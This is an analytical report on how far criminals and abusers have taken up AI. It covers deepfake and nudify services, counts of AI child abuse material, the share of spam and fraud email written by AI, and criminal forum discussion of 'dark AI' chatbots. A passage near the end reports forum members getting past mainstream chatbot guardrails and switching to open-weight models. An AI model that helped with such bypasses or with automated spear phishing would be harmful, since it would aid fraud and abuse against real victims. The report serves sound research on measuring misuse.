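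Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, which is few compared with the number of downloads. Almost half of these accounts had uploaded just one, while a single account had uploaded 975. A count of models mostly reflects how much the most active makers upload, and it could double without anyone new starting to make them.

The choice of site matters a lot here too. Hawkins and colleagues also examined variants of Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image model, on two sites. They classed 11% of the variants on Civitai as deepfake models, compared with 0.3% of those on Hugging Face, so someone who had studied only Hugging Face might have concluded that hardly anyone was making them.

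Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, covered eight sites and found 23,947 image models that makers had tailored for uses the sites prohibit or restrict. About three-quarters were sexual. But the researchers found the models by searching for terms from the sites' lists of restricted content, so that share has the same problem as Deeptrace's 96%, to a greater degree. They also counted every copy separately, and 8,318 of the models were entries in an archive that lists files from other sites.

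More models appeared in April 2025 than in any other month because the archive copied models from Civitai. The archive added about half of that month's models on a single day, 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. New uploads to Civitai itself barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. The peak was a reaction to the rule change, though an analyst could easily mistake it for a surge in demand. Forecasters can't use it to estimate how many people were making or using such models.

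### Traffic to "nudify" services

Traffic to "nudify" services, which edit photographs of clothed people to make them look naked, is a better measure of how many people are interested than a count of files. Ajder and colleagues followed one early app, which launched on 23 June 2019. Its website had 545,162 visits that month, most of them probably within a day of a critical article by Vice. The makers took the app offline, but others soon repackaged and sold it.

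By September 2023, 34 such providers were attracting over 24 million unique visitors a month, according to an analysis by the research company Graphika, cited by Kamachee and colleagues. Spam links advertising the services had increased more than twentyfold since the start of that year. Many of the visitors probably looked without making anything, and anyone who visited three of the sites may have been counted three times. The 2019 episode shows that news coverage can also sharply increase traffic.

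Even taken at face value, 24 million is far below the 100 million users ChatGPT had early on. It is still a very large number for services whose main purpose is abusive, and their traffic had reached that level about a year after capable open-weight image models became available.

### Child abuse material and the problem of small bases

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. In January 2026 it announced that its analysts had found 3,440 photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, a rise of 26,362% (*AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*, 2026).

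The percentage is calculated correctly, but it is extremely unstable because the base is only 13 videos. If analysts had found 13 more videos in 2024, the rise would have been about 13,100%, even with the same 2025 count. The increase of over 3,400 videos is more meaningful.

Half-yearly figures show the curve better than annual totals. IWF's *Major increase in child sexual abuse videos made with AI* (2025) gives a rounded total of 1,300 videos for the first half of 2025 and a total of two for the same period of 2024. The Christian Institute's *AI-made videos of child sex abuse rocket online* (2025) gives the exact count for the first half of 2025 as 1,286. Subtracting the half-year counts from the annual totals gives the counts for the second half of each year.

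| Period | AI videos found | Compared with previous half-year |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 2 | – |
| July–December 2024 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| January–June 2025 | 1,286 | 117 times |
| July–December 2025 | About 2,150 | 1.7 times |

Nearly all of the proportional growth came at the turn of 2025. Extending the annual growth rate would have given a forecast of over 900,000 videos in 2026, while extending the latest half-yearly rate would have given roughly 10,000. I would not trust either forecast, because there are only four data points and the counts depend on where analysts search and what they happen to find.

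Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, the charity's count of reports with AI-generated images rose fivefold, while its video count, which started from a smaller base, rose more than 600-fold.

IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* revises the 2025 total of AI videos to 3,443 and puts 65% of them in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos its analysts saw that year. The count doesn't show whether thousands of people made the AI videos or a few dozen.

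### One company's effect on the American figures

American online companies must report any child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports involving generative AI rose 14-fold from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, then 22-fold to 1.5 million in 2025.

Most of the second jump came from Amazon checking its AI training data. Amazon AI Services filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* confirms that they concerned possible abuse material in AI training data. Amazon removed the material before training its models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). The head of the CyberTipline called the company's volume "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon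 found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

The confusion began because the reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for several different reasons, as Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). Amazon ticked it when an automatic scan matched a file in its training data to a database of known abuse images. The company said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, and that it had set the scan to be over-inclusive, which produced many false positives.

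In the first half of 2025, Amazon accounted for 380,000 of 485,000 reports, or 78%. The New York Times presented the total as a flood of AI-generated images, and journalists and politicians repeated that interpretation for six months.

Excluding Amazon's, NCMEC received roughly 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025, about six times the total for 2024. More than 182,000 involved people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse material. These full-year figures suggest that Pfefferkorn's conclusion that there had never been a massive increase in such material was too strong.

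Of those 182,000 reports, about 145,000 concerned users who, without a written prompt, put an abuse file into an AI tool or used the tool to alter one. Another 30,000 involved attempts to generate material from an uploaded file and a prompt, and only about 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made material. A further 133,000 reports, not counted in the 182,000, had some connection with AI that NCMEC couldn't identify.

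The earlier figures are also an unreliable baseline. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports of all kinds in 2024. If it marked them all as AI-related, other companies and the public filed only about 36,000 AI-related reports that year, and excluding Amazon, such reports rose elevenfold in 2025 instead of sixfold. The 2023 figure is probably too low, because the form had no option for marking individual files as AI-generated until that October.

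Other companies can change the curve in the same way. OpenAI filed about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, more than the total from all sources in 2024. That may reflect some mix of more abuse, more users and better detection. When a company starts looking carefully, the count rises even if its users behave as before, and a careless company adds nothing to the count. Following a fixed group of companies whose methods had not changed would be a much safer way to track abuse.

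From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC staff examined files and classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. Companies had marked only about 11,000 that way. Companies submitted 61.8 million files in 2025 alone, so even if all 158,000 had arrived that year, they would have been under 0.3% of the total. The true share is probably higher because realistic fakes are hard to recognise, but AI-generated files seem to have been a small part of what companies reported.

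### How soon sexual use appeared

People used face-swapping to make pornography as soon as the technology was in public use. The first Reddit forum for face-swapped videos opened on 2 November 2017 and was for pornography. Harmless videos followed within three months. No count from those first months shows which kind was more common, but pornographic videos far outnumbered others among those Deeptrace found in 2019.

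Image generators have a different history. After OpenAI announced its first text-to-image system in early 2021, hobbyists built their own versions and shared them in communities devoted mainly to art, according to Wagner and Cetinic. Sexual use became prominent after the open release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The earliest tailored models that Wang and colleagues found date from that October. One made fetish images, and others drew cartoon characters. The first "Celebrity" model on Civitai appeared in November, the month the site launched. These are the dates of finished, published models, so people had almost certainly made sexual images earlier.

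The gap may have shortened since. When another open-weight image model, Flux, came out in August 2024, uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped that month. By December, 44% of the Flux adapters on the site were made to depict real people. The makers already had an audience, a place to publish and experience with earlier models. The comparison is only rough, because not all of those adapters were for sexual use and a jump in uploads is a different measure from a first appearance.

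Lawful use of image generators probably exceeded unlawful use from the start. Even on Civitai, which is unusually tolerant of adult material, 59% of images were rated safe in January 2023. Among nearly 11,000 variants of Stable Diffusion, Hawkins and colleagues found that 3.7% had names advertising sexual content, and they classed 7.3% as models of real people. Much of the sexual material was also lawful. Nobody has published a comparable split between sexual and other use for open-weight video models.

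The histories of face-swapping software and image generators probably differ largely because the tools had different uses. Early face-swapping software did one thing, and its first community formed around pornography. Image generators were useful to artists, game designers and casual users, so pornographers were only one of many groups that adopted them early.

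## AI-written text in spam, targeted fraud and ordinary writing

Written text allows a more direct test of who adopted AI first. Archives of emails and press releases contain both human and AI writing, so researchers have a total to compare the AI text against, which counts of images usually lack. They can also compare spammers with companies and members of the public over the same months. They can't be certain whether a person or a chatbot wrote a particular email, but they can estimate the AI share of a large batch fairly well.

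### How to estimate a share

AI detectors are programs that look for patterns typical of text from language models, such as words that models overuse or unusually predictable sentences. They flag some human writing and miss some AI writing, so the share of texts a detector flags can differ from the share that AI wrote.

Researchers can correct for this using text from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. People wrote almost all of that text, so nearly everything the detector flags in it is a false positive. Researchers measure how often this happens, and they also test the detector on text written by language models to see how much it catches. Then they run the detector on writing from after the release.

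Suppose a detector flags 5% of human emails and 85% of AI emails. If p is the true AI share of a new batch, the detector will flag this share of the batch:

0.85p + 0.05(1 − p)

If a detector catches 85% of AI-written emails, wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, and flags 29% of all emails, then the share written by AI is p = (0.29 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.30. In a batch of 1,000 emails, AI wrote 300, and the detector caught 255 of them. It also wrongly flagged 35 of the 700 that people wrote.

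The method works worst when AI-written emails are rare. If AI wrote only 1% of the batch, the same detector would flag about 58 emails, and people would have written about 50 of them. This makes adoption hardest to measure in its early months, which matter most for a warning.

The correction also assumes that human writing hasn't changed since the calibration, but people who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it. If that raised the false-positive rate in the example from 5% to 6%, the estimate would be more than a percentage point too high when AI text is rare. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) relies on the same assumption to estimate AI use in research papers, and argues that any change in human vocabulary is smaller and slower than the effect of AI editing.

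### Half of spam, a seventh of targeted fraud

The best evidence on malicious email comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. The emails from the first ten months predate ChatGPT, so the team used them to calibrate three detection methods. They also tested the methods on a varied set of emails they had generated with language models.

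All three methods showed a steady rise in AI use after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise one, the team estimated that AI had written at least 51% of spam by April 2025, but only about 14% of business email compromise messages. They meant these estimates to be conservative. A precise detector rarely labels human writing as AI-written but tends to miss some AI writing, so the true shares were probably higher.

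Some press coverage wrongly applied the 51% to all malicious email, because that category includes business email compromise, where the share was far lower.

The AI share of spam rose continually until early 2024, shot up in March 2024 and then fluctuated from July, according to Greenberg in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*. The AI share of business email compromise spiked to just over a tenth in July 2023 and was only three or four percentage points higher 21 months later.

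Nobody knows what caused the jump in the share of spam written by AI. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia professors who led the study, said in Coker's *AI Now Generates Majority of Spam and Malicious Emails* that attackers may have started using newly released models, or that the mix of spam may have changed. If the mix changed, the share could have jumped without any spammer adopting AI that month, because a group that already used it might have sent more.

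The 51% is a share of emails, and the share of spammers who use AI could be very different. Suppose 99 spammers each send 1,000 emails that they wrote by hand, and one spammer uses AI to send 99,000. AI has written half of the spam, but only 1% of the spammers have adopted it. The Civitai account that uploaded 975 celebrity models poses the same problem. It may be worse for spam, because a tool that makes writing easier also encourages its users to send more.

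Attackers mainly used AI to polish and vary their messages. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the AI-written emails as more formal and linguistically sophisticated than the human ones, with fewer grammatical errors. Some were reworded versions of the same message, apparently to test which wording got past filters and attracted the most clicks. Fraud often relies on urgency, but the AI emails were no more urgent than the human ones, so the tactics had hardly changed. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the polish would have been especially useful to attackers who weren't native English speakers.

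The collection contains only emails that Barracuda caught. If AI helps spam get past filters, as the attackers apparently hoped, the emails that got through were more likely to be AI-written, and the true share is higher than the measured one. If Barracuda's filters had become better at recognising AI writing, the measured share would be too high instead. The emails also all came from Barracuda's customers, and another company's customers might receive a different mix.

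### Complaints, press releases and job advertisements

Ordinary writing changed over much the same period. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,413 company press releases, 304.3 million job advertisements and 15,919 United Nations press releases from January 2022 to September 2024.

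Their method estimates the share of sentences in a whole archive that AI wrote or substantially altered, rather than judging texts one at a time. It does this by finding the mix of human and AI writing that best explains the archive's vocabulary. The team checked the method on test collections with known proportions. When AI had written 10% of the complaints, the estimate was 12.2%, and when it had written none, the estimate was 1.8%. For UN releases with no AI writing, the estimate was 2.5%. The estimates were always too high, usually by two or three percentage points, so the estimate of 3.1% for real UN releases in early 2023 is barely distinguishable from zero.

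After that the estimates rose much too fast for such errors to explain. After a lag of three or four months, the AI share of complaints climbed from a false-positive baseline of 1.5% to 15.3% by August 2023, then rose more slowly to 17.7% a year later. On Newswire, which distributes press releases, the share was 24.3% in December 2023 and 23.8% the following September. In UN releases, it reached 10.1% in the third quarter of 2023 and 13.7% a year later.

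AI-written text increased less in job advertisements. In the full sample of LinkedIn postings, which large employers dominate, only 3–4% of the text appeared to involve AI. Among companies that advertised no more than two jobs a year, the share by October 2023 was 14.1% for those founded after 2015 and only 4.0% for those founded before 1980. This fits the idea that liability and compliance slow AI adoption at established firms, although young companies may also just have younger staff.

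The complaints fit Rogers's picture of educated early adopters less well. In the third quarter of 2024, the AI share was 19.9% in areas with fewer graduates and 17.4% in areas with more. The difference is small, and the figures describe areas rather than the people who complained. But it makes sense if chatbots are most useful to people who find formal letters hard to write.

The growth of AI-written text slowed sharply in all four kinds of writing from late 2023. Either most of the willing users had already started, or newer models had become harder to detect. Liang and colleagues partly tested the second explanation on press releases by recalibrating their method with text from a model released in August 2024. The estimates rose only slightly, so the original method probably hadn't missed a large increase in text from newer models. The recalibrated method would still miss AI text that people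 had edited heavily.

Even if the slowdown was real, it was not a permanent ceiling on AI use in lawful writing. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* estimates that by the end of 2025, almost 90% of papers in a large biomedical archive showed signs of AI writing or editing. It also cites a study that used a different method and got 57% for 2025, and a mid-2025 publisher's survey in which over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing. Scientists are not typical writers, and the two methods' estimates differ by more than 30 percentage points, which is a good reason not to rely on either alone. But even the lower estimate is more than twice the highest share that Liang and colleagues found in any kind of writing a year earlier.

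### Web articles and Facebook pages

AI-written text spread faster in new web articles than in press releases. The marketing company Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language articles and lists published between January 2020 and March 2026, and ran them through three commercial detectors. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that 35.9% of new articles were mainly AI-written within a year of ChatGPT's release, and 48% within two years. The share has stayed at around half since early 2025.

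AI-written text makes up a smaller share of the whole web, because most older pages are still online. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web. It found signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of pages in the July 2026 sample, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch, the figure was 35%. Pew explains that only 10–15% of pages had a date in their code, and those pages aren't a random subset.

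The most careful measurement so far is by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They used two detectors and estimated error rates separately by language, text length and type of website. Their estimate for August 2026 is 24%, more than double Pew's estimate for July.

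Part of that gap probably exists because Pew reported the share of pages that one detector flagged, without correcting for the AI text the detector missed. The two teams also chose and weighted their pages differently. Language can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others, which should have made Pew's figure the higher of the two.

Visokay and colleagues found that the growth of AI text had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 since then. Nearly four-fifths of the increase since 2021 came from the websites that other sites link to least. These include the sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and the study's examples include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. In August 2026, AI text was on 27.5% of pages in the least connected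 group and 11.6% in the most connected one. The least connected group may well include spam sites too, but the pattern resembles the one in job advertisements, where small companies used AI far more than large ones.

Spammers also took up image generators early. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein (2024) studied more than a hundred Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Some of the pages sent viewers to websites full of advertising, and others tried to sell products that didn't exist. One post with an AI image got 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, about a year after Stable Diffusion came out. The study can't show whether spammers adopted image generators before other people, because DiResta and Goldstein chose pages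 that were already using them.

### Did spammers come first?

The table puts the estimates side by side.

| Writing | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Continual rise | Jump in March, then fluctuation | 51% (April) | Emails |
| Business email compromise | Just over 10% (July) | – | 14% (April) | Emails |
| Consumer complaints | 15.3% (August) | 17.7% (August) | – | Sentences |
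| Newswire press releases | 24.3% (December) | 23.8% (September) | – | Sentences |
| UN press releases | 10.1% (third quarter) | 13.7% (third quarter) | – | Sentences |
| New web articles in English | 35.9% (November) | 48% (November) | About half | Articles |

Differences of a few percentage points are not enough to rank these groups, because the studies measured AI use differently. If AI wrote a quarter of the sentences in every press release, Liang and colleagues' method would give 25%, while a detector that judged whole documents might flag all of them or none. The studies also used different thresholds for counting text as AI-written. The spam figure is a deliberate minimum, the web figure covers articles that AI mainly wrote, and the figures for complaints and press releases include sentences that AI only revised.

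The dates when AI use rose are safer to compare than the levels it reached. A detector that misses a constant fraction of AI text lowers the whole curve, but the curve still turns upward in the same month. The AI-written share of complaints, press releases and UN releases grew most during 2023. The share in spam was also rising then, but it rose most sharply in March 2024, after lawful writing had levelled off. This timing is poor support for the claim that spammers adopted AI before everyone else.

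Some spammers may still have been among the first to use AI to write text. The AI-written share of spam seems to have started rising soon after ChatGPT's launch, while the share of complaints and press releases started rising three or four months after the launch. But the shares in those months were so small that detector errors could easily account for the difference.

Spammers seem to have become heavier users of AI than people who write ordinary email. The email security company Mimecast sampled 2,000 emails a month, both harmless and malicious, from January 2022 to March 2025. Its paper *How ChatGPT Upended Email* (2024, later updated) puts the AI-written share at no more than 10% in any month. Mimecast built its own detector, so the comparison with Barracuda's figure of about 50% for spam is rough, but the detector would have to be extremely insensitive to account for the whole difference.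 About half of new web articles were also mainly AI-written in early 2025, almost exactly the same share as for spam, though some of those articles were themselves similar to spam.

So whether spammers adopted AI-written text first depends on whom we compare them with. They were probably ahead of ordinary emailers by 2025, roughly level with web publishers, and not ahead of companies writing press releases.

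Spammers could tolerate errors from the day ChatGPT came out, so error tolerance alone can't explain why the biggest jump came 16 months later. It seems more likely that their old templates worked well enough at first, and that something later made AI text more worthwhile, such as cheaper models or filters that had become better at catching the templates. There is no direct evidence for either cause.

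### Why targeted fraud moved more slowly

Barracuda points out that business email compromise depends on precision, and Coker suggests that AI may not yet have been as good at precision. This would fit the error-tolerance model.

But experiments suggest that AI could already write targeted emails well. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) tested spear phishing, or deceptive emails tailored to one recipient. Emails from human experts and from a fully automated AI system had the same success rate, 54%, and AI with some human help did only slightly better, at 56%. The automated system also researched its targets, and 88% of its profiles were accurate. The experiment didn't test longer frauds, such as impersonating a finance director for weeks, but it makes lack of ability a less convincing explanation.

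A simpler reason may be that targeted fraudsters don't write very much. If one version of an email takes five minutes to write, a spammer who wants 500 versions to confuse a filter would spend nearly 42 hours on them, and AI could save almost all of that time. At that rate, a fraudster who sends 20 careful emails would save at most 100 minutes in an operation that may last for weeks. Most of the work is finding out who pays the bills, and perhaps breaking into a real account, which a chatbot that only drafts emails doesn't do.

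Detector error may also explain part of the gap. Visokay and colleagues had to estimate error rates separately for texts of different lengths, and emails in this kind of fraud are often a line or two asking whether someone is at their desk. If detectors miss AI writing more often in very short messages, then 14% is too low. The true gap with spam would then be narrower, but detectors would have to have missed a very large number of emails for there to be no gap.

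In mid-2023, AI-written text made up about the same share of business email compromise messages as of UN press releases. Nearly two years later, the share in business email compromise had reached only 14%, roughly the level UN press releases had reached in 2024. This evidence suggests that targeted fraudsters adopted AI writing about as quickly as the UN did.

### More AI text without more harm

A rise in the AI share of spam does no extra harm if AI replaces a person who used to write the same message. Suppose a million spam emails produce ten victims. If AI writes 51% of them and its emails are no more effective than human ones, there are still ten victims. If its emails are twice as effective, there are about 15. We can't tell from the share alone which of these has happened, or whether spammers are sending more emails in total.

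The experiments suggest that AI authorship matters much less than personalisation. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports a test with 7,700 participants, in which a program searched the web for each person's email address and used what it found to write a tailored message. These messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, whether those were written by people or AI. Most of the AI spam that Barracuda caught seems to have been generic, with better grammar.

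Reported attacks didn't surge either. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that if language models had transformed phishing, the number of reports should have risen steeply after November 2022, yet industry counts looked stable. It allows that gradual adoption could have delayed the effect, which is important because the counts were from 2024 at the latest, before AI was writing half of spam. Fraud losses could also rise even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

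The greater danger is that AI will make targeted attacks cheap enough to send in bulk. By the spear-phishing experiment's estimate, automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. If fraudsters took advantage of that, the number of tailored emails would be a far better warning than the share of spam written by AI, because that share could stay near 50% even as targeted attacks increased.

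Cidon said of AI-written spam, "This isn't something to panic over—yet," according to *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025). He was more worried about cheap voice cloning, which he expected to make impersonation much more effective, according to *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025). Text detectors can't pick up a phone call in a chief executive's cloned voice. If fraudsters follow a human-written email with such a call, the AI share of business email compromise could stay at 14% while AI becomes much more important to the crime.

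## What criminal forums show about uptake

Cybercrime forums come closer than emails to showing which tools criminals tried and gave up on. Emails show only what criminals sent, while forum members sell each other software and stolen data, ask for help and complain when something doesn't work. Many of these forums are open to anyone, and researchers have archived them for years.

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts, for AI-related words. They kept 97,895 threads that began between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025. The search words included "model" and "prompt", and one matching post was enough to include a whole thread, so the total is not a count of discussions about AI.

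A topic model, a program that groups similar texts, sorted the threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. None of the 11 had more than 100 threads in any month. The program left many threads without a topic, including 43.7% of those on six boards devoted to AI, so its counts are more useful for trends than for totals.

Two people then read about 3,200 threads closely. They chose 600 at random, and a language model selected the rest as relevant to "vibe coding", which means having AI write a program from plain-language instructions. About a fifth of the model's selections were irrelevant. A bigger problem was that its selections made coding look like the main use of AI, while other uses were far more common in the random samples. Anyone who uses AI to monitor forums could make the same mistake.

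The team later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 threads closely to see what had changed.

### Search spam, bots and romance scams

Forum members mostly used AI in small money-making schemes that already relied on automation. Search spammers fill websites with cheap articles, push them up Google's rankings and earn money from advertising. From 2024 they complained of falling income, which they blamed on Google's AI summaries and on people asking chatbots instead of searching. Many responded by using AI to publish even more. Other forum members used AI to run social media bots or write ebooks for sale. Such schemes often made only a few hundred dollars a week, and people still had to do a lot of editing.

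Romance scammers used AI to talk to more people at once, make pictures and clone voices. One person who sold sexual content under a false identity wrote that replying in a cloned voice helped gain customers' trust. But forum members complained that potential victims had become wary of automated messages, or were turning to chatbots for company. Some scammers moved to fewer, more personal conversations and charged more for them. One sceptic guessed that if 5,000 members copied a fake-influencer scheme discussed there, 4,995 would fail.

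Search spammers and ebook sellers fit the error-tolerance model well, but they are weaker evidence about crime. Search spam violates Google's rules but is often legal, as is selling a dull ebook. A forum member who takes up AI may be a cybercriminal, an aggressive marketer or a programmer talking about a day job.

The researchers found very little use of AI in the more technical businesses, such as ransomware or renting out networks of infected computers. Until the end of 2025, criminals almost never discussed using AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to run servers or move money. So the prediction that criminals would start with the dull parts of their work was only half right. They used AI early for writing and pictures, but hardly at all for administration until 2026.

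### Coding assistants and the claim that criminals follow industry

Before 2026, forum members who could already program used chatbots much as other programmers did, to explain error messages and write routine code. Novices gained little. They often couldn't tell which part of a program was broken, and one experienced member warned that beginners would struggle even to ask a chatbot for the right fix. They also had an easier option, because the forums were full of cheap or free ready-made scripts.

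There was a social reason too. Many newcomers wanted to belong to a community of hackers, and a chatbot couldn't give them that.

Use of coding assistants took off in January 2026, when forum members started using Anthropic's Claude in large numbers, at about the same time as the lawful software industry. They mostly used it for ordinary programming that any online business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results, while skilled members complained that freelance work was getting scarcer and prices were falling. In a typical thread, a member announced a finished AI-assisted project and then admitted that nobody would pay for it.

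This is the best evidence that criminals follow industry, though "follow" is slightly misleading because both groups apparently responded to the same improvement in the same products. The comparison rests on close reading of threads and general knowledge of the industry rather than measurements of adoption in each group, so a lag of a few months in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

Sancho and Ciancaglini, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, looked at criminal forums in 2023 and concluded in *Hype vs. Reality* that criminals were using AI in the same way as everyone else. They also thought ChatGPT had made it much easier to become a cybercriminal. Forum threads from the next three years support the first conclusion much better than the second.

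*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* makes a related forecast that new criminal markets will emerge if and when lawful companies manage to automate whole jobs with AI agents. Anyone who accepts this forecast has reason to watch business software at least as closely as the forums.

### "Dark AI" products

Chatbots sold specifically for crime, which researchers call "dark AI", got the most press attention of any product. Sellers advertised them as free of guardrails and sometimes as trained on hacking material. Sancho and Ciancaglini traced the first famous one, WormGPT, from its announcement in March 2023 to its release that June at €100 a month. Its maker stopped selling it on 8 August, complaining of bad publicity. In late July, a Telegram channel had begun advertising FraudGPT, DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT. Those adverts were gone by August, and the two researchers found no proof that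 any of the four products had worked. They suspected that most simply passed questions to an ordinary chatbot.

In the CrimeBB threads, people asked for free access to dark AI, speculated about the future of hacking and posted excitedly about chatbots that would discuss crime. Hardly anyone described using these tools successfully. Self-described developers of one much-publicised product wrote in 2024 that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

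Better-connected criminals might have known of better products. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) partly test this in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*. They had access to invitation-only forums through Flare, a company that monitors them, and analysed 163 threads from January to July 2025. Fifty threads discussed criminal AI products and named 27, but 21 of these came up only once or twice. Sixty-one threads discussed lawful products, and more than half of those threads mentioned ChatGPT. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, the threads on criminal products described short-lived services and disputes over quality.

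Dark AI did have customers. A breach of WormGPT in 2026 exposed the details of roughly 19,000 users (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*). WormGPT never reached 25 threads at a time in the CrimeBB data, so thread counts can badly understate how many people sign up for a product. The user list doesn't show how many of them used WormGPT to commit a crime or how many were merely curious.

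Guardrails on mainstream chatbots seem to have made misuse harder. Forum members reported early successes in bypassing them, but from late 2024 they complained that methods that worked were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models on their own machines and found them slower and less capable. That disadvantage could shrink as open models improve.

Prices are another source of evidence. In 2023 one seller charged a dollar for each AI-made nude picture of a woman the customer chose. Customers would have had little reason to pay if they could easily have made the pictures themselves. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* therefore suggests tracking such prices to measure how well guardrails are working. This is a good idea because prices reflect what buyers will pay for, but a price could also fall just because more sellers were competing.

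### Six stages of fraud on Dread

The CrimeBB study covers many kinds of forum. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) looked closely at one, Dread, a Reddit-like forum accessible only through the anonymity network Tor. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, written between February 2018 and January 2026, from nine communities about fraud, and sorted the communities into six stages. The first three stages (hacking tools, stolen card data and fraud techniques) are mainly for sharing knowledge. The other three deal with false identities, bank fraud and laundering.

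The team searched for 32 AI-related expressions and found 1,102 posts and comments that contained at least one, or 0.30% of the total.

| Stage | Posts and comments | With AI terms | Share | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (hacking) | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% | 14 | 668 |
| Acquisition (stolen cards) | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% | 6 | 90 |
| Technique (fraud methods) | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% | 58 | 228 |
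| Identity (forged documents) | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% | 5 | 25 |
| Execution (banks) | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% | 0 | 3 |
| Extraction (laundering) | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% | 0 | 5 |

Mentions of AI rose from 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to about 27 per month afterwards. The paper's figure of 29 comes from dividing by 35 months, but the data cover 38.

Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that discussion of AI was concentrated in the knowledge-sharing stages. Their text puts those stages' share at 86%, though the figures in their table add up to 97%. Those stages also produced 91% of all posts and comments, so a high share is to be expected. Without the hacking community, AI terms appear at similar rates in the remaining knowledge-sharing content (0.14%), which includes discussion of fraud techniques, and in content from the last three stages (0.11%), which includes document forgery.

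The finding does hold for banks and laundering. If AI had come up as often in those communities as it did at the technique stage, there would have been about 11 mentions in the bank communities and 19 in the laundering communities, instead of three and five. The search may have missed some interest, because its list of terms left out DeepSeek, the second most mentioned lawful product in the threads that Dupont and colleagues studied. The list also relied heavily on product names, so the search would have missed a launderer who just wrote "AI".

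The team also tested whether posts about AI attracted more comments than other posts in the same stage, using only posts from after ChatGPT's release. They compared every possible pair of one AI post and one other post. Their measure, r, is the share of pairs in which the AI post had more comments, minus the share in which it had fewer.

| Stage | AI posts | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 135 | +0.03 | No detectable difference (p = 0.52) |
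| Technique | 60 | +0.18 | Somewhat more replies (p = 0.02) |
| Acquisition | 29 | +0.37 | Many more replies (p < 0.001) |
| All stages | 232 | +0.13 | Slightly more replies (p < 0.001) |

Among people who traded stolen cards, a typical post about AI received eight comments, compared with four for other posts. The hackers, who talked about AI far more often, treated it as an ordinary subject. Sundriyal and colleagues plausibly interpret this as a novelty effect that wears off. The last three stages had too few AI posts to test.

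Some communities also discuss more on the forums than others. Across all subjects, the median post about laundering drew four comments, compared with three in the knowledge-sharing stages and two in the identity and bank communities. Many posts about forged documents and banks seem to be adverts whose readers continue in private. A lack of discussion about AI is therefore weaker evidence of low uptake in those communities than among launderers, who discuss their problems at length.

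### A lead time built on eight mentions

The bank community first mentioned AI 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the laundering community first mentioned it after 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues argue that monitoring the knowledge-sharing stages could give early warning, and they offer those delays as a preliminary estimate of the lead time.

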